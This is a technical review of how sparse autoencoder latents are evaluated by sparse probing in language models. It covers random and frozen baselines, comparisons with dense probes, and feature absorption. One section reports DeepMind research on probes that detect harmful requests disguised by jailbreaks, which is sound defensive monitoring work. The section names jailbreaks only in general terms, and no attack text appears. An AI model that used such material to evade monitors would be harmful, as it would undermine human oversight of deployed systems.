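*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different kind of probe, one that predicts whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which tests how well the probe can recover position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between state and label. All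 50 main probes had a higher AUC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The same idea would work for the earlier mix of book and software reviews, in which a latent for books predicts sentiment with 70% accuracy. Shuffling the sentiment labels within each category would not change that accuracy. A sparse probe that also reaches 70% on the real labels may therefore have found only the category, but a probe that reaches 90% must have found something else as well.

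### How Korznikov and colleagues freeze an SAE

Control tasks change the labels. Korznikov and colleagues instead keep SAEBench's labels and randomise parts of the SAE, in three ways:

- *Frozen decoder*: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each decoder direction may move, but only while its cosine similarity with its starting value is at least 0.8. After each training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved too far.
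- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

There are two kinds of random vectors, "iso" and "cov". Iso vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Cov vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as real activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens, so they tend to point in directions in which the activations vary a lot. The cov baselines therefore use some information about the trained model.

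The SAEs read layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where they have 131,072 latents. All of them trained on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with the same data order and settings. Korznikov and colleagues used a single seed for their sweep over L0 values from 80 to 320, and three seeds at an L0 of 160. These are the mean top-1 accuracies over the three seeds. An asterisk means that the trained SAE did significantly better than the baseline (p < 0.05):

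| SAE | Gemma layer 12, BatchTopK | Gemma layer 12, JumpReLU | Gemma layer 19, BatchTopK | Gemma layer 19, JumpReLU | Llama, BatchTopK | Llama, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.704 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.798 |
| Frozen decoder, iso | 0.669* | 0.702 | 0.709* | 0.727* | 0.709 | 0.685* |
| Frozen decoder, cov | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.730* | 0.727* | 0.689* | 0.500* |
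| Soft-frozen decoder, iso | 0.659* | 0.672 | 0.758 | 0.736* | 0.752 | 0.768 |
| Frozen encoder, iso | 0.638* | 0.635* | 0.722* | 0.701* | 0.713 | 0.682* |
| Frozen encoder, cov | 0.609* | 0.652* | 0.638* | 0.650* | 0.681* | 0.620* |

The score of 0.500 comes from an SAE that failed to train. It explained none of the variance in the activations, so its score is not evidence about random directions. The score does show how accurate guessing is. A probe with no useful information was right exactly half the time, so the tasks in these runs must be balanced on average.

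### Do the baselines match trained SAEs?

Korznikov and colleagues claim that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs on sparse probing, citing 0.69 against 0.72, the rounded scores of the cov frozen decoder and the trained BatchTopK SAE at layer 12. That gap is too small to be reliable with three seeds (p is about 0.09), but "match" is too strong as a general claim.

The trained SAE has the higher mean in all 30 comparisons, and the difference is significant in 21, or 20 of 29 without the failed run. If training made no difference, we would expect only one or two significant results. The comparisons aren't independent, since each set of trained SAEs appears in five of them, and a set that scored high by chance would lead in all five. But a lead in all six columns would be surprising if it were due to chance.

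The nine nonsignificant comparisons aren't evidence that the scores are equal either. On Llama, the trained BatchTopK SAEs score 5.7 points higher than the iso frozen decoder, a sizeable gap, but the trained scores vary so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 3.9 points) that three runs are too few to establish a difference.

The gap to the best baseline ranges from 0.2 percentage points for JumpReLU at layer 12 to 7.7 for JumpReLU at layer 19. Korznikov and colleagues report the larger gap as 9.5% of the trained SAE's score of 0.813. This relative gap understates the difference because guessing alone would score 0.5. If we count only accuracy above 0.5, the best baseline achieves 99% of the trained SAE's score at layer 12 and 75% at layer 19. These figures slightly favour the baselines because the highest of five noisy scores tends to be too high.

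The top-5 accuracies are less favourable to the baselines:

| SAE | Gemma layer 12, BatchTopK | Gemma layer 12, JumpReLU | Gemma layer 19, BatchTopK | Gemma layer 19, JumpReLU | Llama, BatchTopK | Llama, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.849 | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.874 | 0.882 |
| Frozen decoder, iso | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.779 | 0.771 |
| Frozen decoder, cov | 0.797 | 0.790 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.500 |
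| Soft-frozen decoder, iso | 0.723 | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.858 | 0.848 | 0.842 |
| Frozen encoder, iso | 0.731 | 0.747 | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.766 |
| Frozen encoder, cov | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.791 | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.751 |

The gap between the trained SAEs and the best baseline is larger at k = 5 than at k = 1, except for JumpReLU at layer 19. For BatchTopK at layer 19, the trained SAEs misclassify 10% of texts and the best baseline misclassifies 17%. Korznikov and colleagues don't give significance tests for these scores. Applying their test to the published means and standard deviations shows that the trained SAEs score significantly higher than the best baseline in all four Gemma columns but in neither Llama column. The Gemma result for JumpReLU at layer 19 is only just significant.

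Korznikov and colleagues read the top-5 results as evidence against the view that SAEs represent concepts with small groups of latents instead of single ones. The results seem to fit that view better than this reading suggests, since training helps more when the probe can combine several latents. However, their narrower conclusion holds that an accuracy of 0.70 at layer 12 isn't evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions, because an SAE with random decoder directions can reach it.

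### A frozen decoder still has a trained encoder

A sparse probe uses only latent activations, which the encoder computes. The decoder directions affect these activations only indirectly, by influencing what the encoder learns during training.

A frozen-decoder SAE on Gemma-2-2B therefore still has about 170 million trained encoder weights. Its score of 0.692 shows that training can produce a useful encoder even when the decoder directions stay random, but not that random latents predict the concepts almost as well as trained ones. An SAE with a frozen encoder tests that better, because its latents are random projections of the activation with learned thresholds.

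Accordingly, the trained SAEs are significantly better in 11 of the 12 top-1 comparisons with frozen encoders, 8 of the 12 with frozen decoders (including the failed run), and 2 of the 6 with soft-frozen decoders. For BatchTopK at layer 12, the better frozen encoder scores 0.638, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for single residual-stream coordinates at that layer. A large set of random projections thus seems no better than the model's own coordinates, even though it contains 32 times as many candidates for the probe. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the one-point difference between them means little.

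The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 directions being able to reach an arbitrary feature direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This calculation requires an exact match, and a latent can be useful without one. Suppose that a decoder direction starts at $u$, and that $f$ is the direction of a feature perpendicular to it. Training may move the decoder direction to

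$$0.8\,u + 0.6\,f$$

A soft-frozen direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, which is just within the limit, and of 0.6 with a feature. That is strong alignment, since two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even a limit of 0.95 would allow a similarity of 0.31 with the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested stricter limits with a BatchTopK SAE at layer 12:

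| Minimum similarity with the starting direction | Highest possible similarity with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 |

Explained variance falls steadily, while top-1 accuracy changes by less than 0.035, its standard deviation between seeds. The paper takes this as evidence that probing is insensitive to whether the SAE has learned meaningful directions. But the score may instead depend mainly on the encoder, which none of these limits constrains. Limiting how far the encoder weights can move would help to decide between these explanations.

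Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines on the same data and compare them on each metric separately, with several seeds if possible. For claims about sparse probing, the comparison with the frozen encoder should count most.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Frozen baselines still use activations from a trained language model, so their scores benefit from what the model has learned. Researchers test how much of a score depends on that learning by training an ordinary SAE on a model with random weights.

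Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one set on the finished model and another on the model at initialisation, with 100 million tokens for each. SAEs on the finished model did significantly better at sparse probing. Those on the untrained model scored about the same as, or worse than, probes on its raw coordinates. The high scores of ordinary SAEs therefore depend on what the language model has learned.

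In the same experiment, dense probes reached 94% on the finished model and 84% on the untrained one. Guessing gives about 50% if these tasks are balanced too, so more than three quarters of the dense probes' advantage over guessing on these tasks was already there with the untrained model.

The dense probe's 84% accuracy on the untrained model probably comes from the words themselves. An untrained model assigns each token a random vector, and the average of these vectors over a text roughly records which tokens the text contains and how often. A dense probe on that average is therefore roughly a bag-of-words classifier. Karvonen and colleagues don't report a true bag-of-words classifier, which could do better than 84% because it would have the exact counts. The untrained model's result suggests that many SAEBench labels are fairly easy to predict from vocabulary.

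Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with models at initialisation and with models whose weights they replaced with random values of the same mean and variance. In one version of these randomised models, they kept the trained token embeddings.

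The main measure was automated interpretability. A language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to judge whether the latent fires on marked tokens in other texts. In many settings, SAEs on random models scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones, though the gap was wider for smaller models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, which removed even the information about which token it was.

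The two results are compatible because they concern different properties of a latent. A latent that fires only on the word "guitar" is easy to describe, so it gets a high interpretability score. But it predicts poorly whether a text is a review of a musical instrument, because many such reviews never mention guitars. Heap and colleagues found evidence that latents in random models are similarly narrow. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, while in random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

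Karvonen and colleagues' interpretability scores fit this account. SAEs on the fully trained Pythia-1B scored only slightly higher than those on the untrained model, even though sparse probing clearly separated the two. Karvonen and colleagues used a somewhat different interpretability test, which may explain part of the remaining difference from Heap and colleagues' results.

### Recovering the same latents with another seed

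No control described so far tests whether an SAE has found the model's true features, because nobody knows what those are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three types 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The concepts in SAEBench, such as French or positive sentiment, are common in ordinary text. A good sparse probing score may therefore be weak evidence about an SAE's latents for rare concepts.

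How badly SAEs do on synthetic data depends on how researchers construct it. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied the number of true directions in a space of 768 dimensions. When all directions were equally common, the average cosine similarity between the learned directions and their true counterparts changed as follows:

| True directions | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
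| About 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| About 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| About 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| About 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

TopK fails here with 16 directions per dimension, yet it recovered 99.9% of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' simplest setting, which had 32 per dimension but fewer active at once. Choi and colleagues point out that nobody knows which setting best resembles a real model. The synthetic failures therefore suggest that real SAEs may miss features, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

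Choi and colleagues also found errors in the encoder. With about 3,000 true directions, the ReLU SAE's decoder was almost perfect, but its latent activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the decoder fixed and calculating the best sparse activations separately for each input raised the correlation to 0.98. Sparse probes use the activations, so encoder errors can lower an SAE's probing score even when its directions are right.

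The proposed method, ConSDL, does this calculation throughout training instead of using a learned encoder. It also penalises latents that are active together and have very similar directions. One of its aims is consistency, meaning that two training runs with different seeds should learn the same latents. On real vision and language models, ConSDL improved the consistency of directions by 17.6% and of activations by 35.9% over the average of six types of SAE. In the synthetic tests, more consistent methods also tended to recover more of the ground truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations.

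Sparse probing can't replace such a test, because different latents can give the same score. If each seed draws new random vectors, two frozen decoders share essentially no directions. Yet over three seeds, the top-1 accuracy of the iso frozen decoder for BatchTopK at layer 12 had a standard deviation of only 0.010, compared with 0.026 for the trained SAE. Even consistent directions don't necessarily correspond to concepts. Principal components, for example, come out nearly the same every time on a large sample of activations, but each one need not match a concept.

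## Comparing sparse probes with probes on the full activations

A dense probe uses every coordinate of the model's activation, so its score is the natural baseline for a sparse probe. The comparison also matters in practice, because someone who wants to detect spam or harmful requests from a model's activations can use either kind of probe. If SAEs have found the concepts the model uses, a probe built from those concepts might be the better detector.

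### Why fewer inputs could help or hurt

An activation in Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 coordinates, so a linear probe on it has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of 1,000 texts, including one with mistakes. Only the penalty on the weights limits this. A probe on 16 latents has just 17 numbers to fit. If one of those latents tracks the concept, a few wrong labels should hardly change the result, and the probe is less able to fit small quirks of the training texts. A person can also look up what each latent responds to. However, choosing 16 latents from 100,000 or more can itself overfit when there are few training texts.

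There are also reasons to expect the sparse probe to be less accurate. The SAE computes its latents from the activation and reconstructs it imperfectly, so some information is lost. The SAE may have no latent for the concept, or may spread the concept over many latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an example from a model of physics data, in which a linear probe on all 256 coordinates predicted the error in a reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed the validation criteria for that task.

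It is tempting to conclude that a dense probe must win whenever training data are plentiful, because latents can't contain information that the activation lacks. But latents can put the information in a more convenient form. Let $x$ be one coordinate of the activation, and suppose that an SAE has two latents that depend only on it:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, -x - 1)$$

The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is positive exactly when $x$ is above 1 or below −1. A linear probe on $x$ can't express that rule because it has a single cut-off. Only experiments can show whether this advantage, or the resistance to overfitting, outweighs the losses.

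### The 113 tasks and the quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest such experiment. They collected 113 binary tasks, many of them deliberately hard, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence answers the question before it. Easier tasks included detecting whether a text contains a phrase such as "living room". They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents, and trained probes on the top 16 or 128 latents. All probes used the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. This choice may favour the dense probes, because they did best at that layer.

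The sparse probes faced five methods that use the original activations:

- logistic regression, the usual dense probe
- logistic regression on the leading principal components
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

Counting how often an SAE probe has the highest test AUC would not tell a practitioner much, because nobody knows the test AUC when choosing a method. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two toolkits, an approach they call the "quiver of arrows". For a set of methods $P$, the practitioner picks the one with the best validation AUC:

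$$p^*(P) = \arg\max_{p \in P}\ \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{val}}_p$$

If $S$ is the set of SAE probes, the value of adding them to $P$ is the change in test AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(P \cup S)} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(P)}$$

Adding an SAE probe to the options can lower test AUC. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.91 on the validation texts and 0.92 on the test texts, while an SAE probe has 0.93 and 0.90. The practitioner switches to the SAE probe because its validation AUC is higher, and test AUC falls by 0.02.

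Adding several SAE probes at once makes such mistakes more likely, since one of them may do well on the validation texts by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage, but they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline in ordinary conditions, and the SAE probe still did worse.

### Results in ordinary and difficult conditions

With plenty of correctly labelled, balanced data, the rule chose an SAE probe on only 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected something like this, because a dense probe has little trouble learning from good data. They hoped for an advantage in four harder settings:

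| Setting | How they compared the probes | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | Two toolkits | Often chosen, but no overall gain |
| One class much rarer than the other | Two toolkits | Chosen more often at extreme imbalances, but no overall gain |
| Wrong labels in the training set | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Better on some tasks, but no consistent advantage |
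| Test texts unlike the training texts (covariate shift) | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

In the last two settings, the validation data don't represent the test data, because some validation labels are wrong or the test texts are of a different kind. Validation AUC is therefore a poor guide to the best method, so the comparison in these settings has only one probe on each side.

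With a handful of training examples, most methods reach a perfect validation AUC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The frequent choice of SAE probes on small training sets therefore does not show that they are better. With three examples or fewer, they also chose each method's settings by its AUC on the training examples themselves.

Their test of scarce data leaves out a case that matters in monitoring, where positives are very rare but negatives are abundant. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several types of probe, including SAE probes with k = 1,024, on one to ten positives. For the five best probes, using 1,750 negatives instead of a balanced set raised the average AUC for spam by 0.045, and using 340 negatives on a test of honesty raised it by 0.055. The benefit almost disappeared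 with 50 to 150 positives. A comparison that reduces both classes together may therefore understate how well either kind of probe works with a few positives and thousands of negatives.

CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with many doubtful labels, illustrates how a classifier can resist wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a single-latent classifier, an SAE probe with k = 128 and logistic regression on the original labels, then scored them against the majority vote of three language models. The classifiers did about equally well overall, but on sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single latent did best and logistic regression did worst. The SAE learned its latents without labels, so wrong labels can't change what a latent responds to. However, logistic regression also gave badly labelled sentences high scores for ungrammaticality, so finding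 the errors didn't require an SAE.

### When the texts change

To test the probes under covariate shift, Kantamneni and colleagues trained them on ordinary data and tested them on 300 altered examples per task. They translated some texts, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used harder versions of two language tests. SAE probes often lost more performance than logistic regression.

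The "living room" task shows one reason. The best latent had an AUC of at least 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The latent detected the English phrase well, but the task required detecting the phrase's meaning.

Irrelevant latents could be another reason. The researchers tried pruning, keeping only the latent that a language model ranked as the most relevant of the top eight. This helped slightly with "living room" and raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.052 for the task about questions and answers. For the third task, recognising politicians, pruning lowered the AUC by 0.077. The preprint's main text calls this change an increase, but its appendix says that pruning failed on this task, and the conclusion that the task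 needs all eight latents makes sense only if the AUC fell.

Even the successful pruning recovered little of what the probes lost in the shift, so irrelevant latents can't be the main cause of the loss. The ranking was also imperfect. For "living room", it put last a latent described as responding to laboratory materials, but that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on French texts, at 0.648. Either the description was wrong or the French test set was unusual in some way.

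Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the main tests, except covariate shift, on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and again found no advantage for SAE probes. They used a single SAE with an L0 of only 55. Since a higher L0 had helped on Gemma, the Llama experiment is a weaker test of SAEs than the Gemma experiments.

### Why the first results looked better

Kantamneni and Engels had published a more favourable account of the project a few months earlier, after a two-week research sprint. They used just over 60 datasets and probes with 100 latents. Across datasets and training sizes, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, rising to 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but withdrew this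 conclusion when they published the full study in February 2025.

The scarce-data results from the two versions can be reconciled. The first version counted wins on test texts, and SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when training data was scarce. To benefit from the wins, a practitioner would have to know in advance which tasks they will occur on, and validation on a few examples isn't enough to determine that. Some wins were surely also noise, since an AUC of 0.90 on 300 balanced test examples has a standard error of about 0.018.

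The baseline in the scarce-data comparison was already strong, because the researchers chose the best of five methods by test AUC. In the label-noise experiments, they used only logistic regression and acknowledged doing little tuning. A weaker baseline therefore explains the lost advantage with wrong labels more plausibly than the one with scarce data, although no experiment isolates the effect of each change.

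### What better pooling does to the comparison

The comparison depends most clearly on the baseline when probes use the whole text instead of its last token. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Over the tokens of each text, they took the maximum of each latent for the SAE probes and of each activation coordinate for the baseline.

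The treatment looks equal but suits only the latents. A latent's maximum can show that its concept occurred somewhere in the text. The coordinates of the residual stream rarely stand for single concepts, and their maxima may come from different tokens, so the pooled vector need not resemble the activation on any one of them. Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that learns where to look:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

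Here $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$. Training fits a vector $q$, which determines the weight $a_t$ on each token, and a vector $v$, which is used to score each token for the concept. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

With max pooling, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. Their share fell to 8.7% when dense probes could also use attention pooling and validation AUC was used to choose between the pooled and last-token versions of both probe types. On a test of physical common sense, for example, the last-token dense probe had an AUC of 0.885 and the attention-pooled probe 0.903, while the best of six SAE probes had 0.854. The percentages match only one win without pooling, nine with max pooling and four in the final comparison, out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60.

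Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. Their best classifiers pooled over tokens, recorded each latent only as on or off, and used all the latents, so they were not sparse probes. Their baseline on the model's own activations used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same on-or-off coding, with a threshold of 1, and it made their SAE probes worse.

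Pooling may not account for the whole disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the two studies also differ in their choice of latents, classifiers and baselines, and that no experiment separates these causes. The favourable results show that SAE latents can support good classifiers, but not that these classifiers are better than an equally well-designed probe on the activations.

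### Detecting harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

A probe meant for monitoring has to work on inputs its designers didn't foresee. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this, in which they tried to detect requests with harmful intent even when a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) disguises the request. They expected sparse probes to do well because they assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents.

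The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some examples wrapped requests in four kinds of jailbreak, and others made a harmful-looking request innocuous, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The 3,850 examples in the shifted test came from other datasets and used two jailbreaks and two ways of making requests innocuous that were not in the training data.

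The probes were trained on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Dense linear probes were almost perfect, even on the shifted test. Probes on single latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. With five or more latents, the sparse probes nearly matched the dense ones on unshifted data, but the gap was wider on the shifted test, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Choosing the latents by mean difference and by L1 regression gave similar results, so a bad selection rule is unlikely to explain the gap.

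The researchers suspected that the SAEs lacked latents for concepts specific to chats, because Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on the model's own answers. Fine-tuning the SAEs on such conversations improved the sparse probes, but they still did worse than the dense probes. Dense probes also did slightly worse on the SAEs' reconstructed activations than on the original ones, which shows that the reconstructions were missing some information. That loss was small, so reconstruction error probably explains only part of the gap between sparse and dense probes.

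The SAE was more useful for inspecting the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such formatting differences before the main comparison. This also helped the dense probes, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the experiment understates the benefit of having an SAE. However, a researcher may be able to find such shortcuts without one. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a dense probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most to punctuation, the same shortcut that an SAE latent had revealed. The latents mainly make this kind of inspection quicker, because public tools already describe many of them. They can also expose several shortcuts separately, whereas a dense probe combines what it has learned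 into one direction.

### Have newer autoencoders closed the gap?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs scored slightly higher on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. More recent work has often compared new methods with other SAEs. On the same 113 tasks, Choi and colleagues found that ConSDL, their replacement for the usual SAE encoder, performed close to the strongest SAEs with one or five latents. This shows that latents can be made more reproducible without reducing accuracy, but a method can match the best SAE and still score far below a dense probe.

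*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares sparse probes with k = 1, 20 and 100 against a dense probe, the same dense probe without the first principal component, that component alone, and 20 random active latents. With these controls, a researcher can tell whether a dense probe's lead depends on one high-variance direction. The protocol also selects the latents again within each round of cross-validation, without using the validation texts.

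The clearest measurement of the gap comes from synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations built from known features, with labels for whether each feature is present. Logistic regression on the activations predicted the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design, a version of the Matryoshka SAE, peaked at about 0.88. A perfect SAE would have one latent per feature and an F1 of 1, so the shortfall must come from the SAEs. With real text, a low score could also mean that the label doesn't match any feature of the model.

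### Would a perfect autoencoder win?

The DeepMind results led to a public exchange between Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind them, and Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher. Nanda said people had hoped SAEs would completely decompose activations into crisp, interpretable concepts, and he argued that such a decomposition should have done better on this task. He would have accepted a sparse probe that came close to the dense one, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or because the SAE is bad.

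Marks replied that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find crisp or complete concepts. He expects that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even with a perfect SAE.

A hypothetical example shows how Marks could be right. Suppose a perfect SAE has separate latents for violence, deception and instructions, each either 0 or 1, with perpendicular decoder directions. Half of the training prompts are harmful. Half of the harmful prompts involve violence and the other half deception, while the harmless prompts involve neither. All the harmful prompts are instructions. Of the harmless prompts, 10% are instructions and 90% are questions.

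A probe with k = 1 selects the latent for instructions, which gives 95% accuracy, compared with 75% for violence or deception alone. If half of the prompts in each class are instructions at test time, its accuracy falls to 50%. A dense probe can add violence and deception together, which separates the classes perfectly. With a weak penalty, it learns roughly the rule with the widest margin between the classes, which gives instructions no weight, so its accuracy stays at 100%. Even though nothing is wrong with the SAE, the sparse probe does worse because the limit on k prevents it from combining violence and deception, leaving instructions as the most accurate single latent in training.

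This explains the failure of single latents better than it explains the rest of DeepMind's results. Smith and colleagues tried up to 50 latents, which should be enough to include a few relevant concepts as well as the shortcuts. The argument works at k = 50 only if harmful intent depends on many more concepts than they had assumed, or if weighting the right ones barely improves the probe's fit to the training data.

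Nanda's inference depends on three assumptions: that a complete decomposition would express harmful intent in a few latents, that the probe would learn from the training data to use them, and that a probe using them would generalise well. The first is doubtful even for a perfect SAE, because the labels come from people and, as a reader of the DeepMind post pointed out, the model may have its own, slightly different notion of harm. An SAE that captured the model's notion exactly would then still match the benchmark's labels imperfectly. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

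Nanda also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on these assumptions. People care about detecting harmful intent, and if dense probes do it better, this counts against using SAEs for it. He stresses that the probing results are only one reason for his pessimism, along with SAEs' failures on other tasks and their known defects. Marks accepts that defects such as poor reconstruction are evidence against SAEs in particular. But he thinks that when a simple classifier does better, it often shows that the task had little need for interpretability, whatever the method.

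He proposes a different test, in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the probe may use. In the invented example, removing the latent for instructions leaves those for violence and deception, and a sparse probe with k = 2 is then right every time, before and after the shift. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar pruning experiment with a language model as the judge, but the results were mixed and covered only three tasks. Such a test uses a distinctive advantage of SAE latents, which is that someone can recognise an unwanted cue without having labelled examples of it. It also requires the latents' descriptions to match what they do on new texts, and the description of the English-only "living room" latent did not.

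## Concepts split across latents or missing from them

The latent that detected "living room" in English but not in French missed part of the concept that the task required. Latents can also miss part of a concept within a single language, and the usual training objective rewards some of these gaps. In *feature splitting*, an SAE divides one concept among several narrower latents. In *feature absorption*, a general latent does not activate on some of its cases because a more specific latent represents the concept there.

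### Why sparsity rewards gaps

Every pig is a mammal, so a latent for mammals and a latent for pigs would both fire on the word "pig". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is redundant. If the SAE instead has one latent for "pig" and another for "any mammal except a pig", only one has to fire for any given mammal.

Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can move from the first solution to the second without any reconstruction error on the way. Let $m$ and $g$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "mammal" and "pig". The model's activation is $m + g$ on a pig and $m$ on any other mammal. Let the mammal latent have the encoder direction $m - \delta g$ and the decoder direction $m$, and let the pig latent have $g$ and $g + \delta m$. At $\delta = 0$ the latents are separate, and at $\delta = 1$ absorption is complete. On a pig, the mammal latent's activation is $1 - \delta$ and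 the pig latent's is 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,m + (g + \delta m) = m + g$$

for any $\delta$. If $q_{\text{pig}}$ and $q_{\text{other}}$ are the shares of inputs with pigs and with other mammals, the average sum of the two activations is

$$q_{\text{pig}}\,(2-\delta) + q_{\text{other}}$$

This sum falls as $\delta$ rises, so training with a sparsity penalty pushes towards full absorption. If 5% of inputs are pigs and 20% are other mammals, full absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the pig latent's decoder direction to be longer than 1. If the SAE fixes that length at 1, the pig latent has to fire at √2 instead, and the sum still falls, but only to 0.27.

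TopK SAEs don't penalize activations, but keeping the mammal latent inactive lets another latent be active in its place, which can improve the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a small BatchTopK SAE trained on synthetic data.

The same saving can split a concept completely. Suppose every mammal in the data were a pig or a cow. If the latents for both animals absorbed the mammal direction, the general mammal latent would no longer need to fire, and the SAE could use it for something else.

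Absorption can also be partial. In one synthetic experiment, the general feature varied in strength, so the specific latent could not always represent it at the right strength. The general latent fired at 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and at 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. It stopped firing when the general feature's strength dropped from 1.00 to 0.75.

### Latents for first letters

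The main evidence from language models concerns spelling, where the correct label is unambiguous. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then a new word whose first letter the model had to name. For each letter, they trained a dense probe on the residual-stream activations at the new word, using 80% of the words, and tested it on the rest. They compared these probes with latents from every Gemma Scope residual-stream SAE of about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B to check that absorption occurs in those models.

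No Gemma Scope SAE had letter latents as good as the dense probes. The best latents tended to have high precision and low recall at a low L0, and low precision and high recall at a high L0. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, although the best L0 differed between letters.

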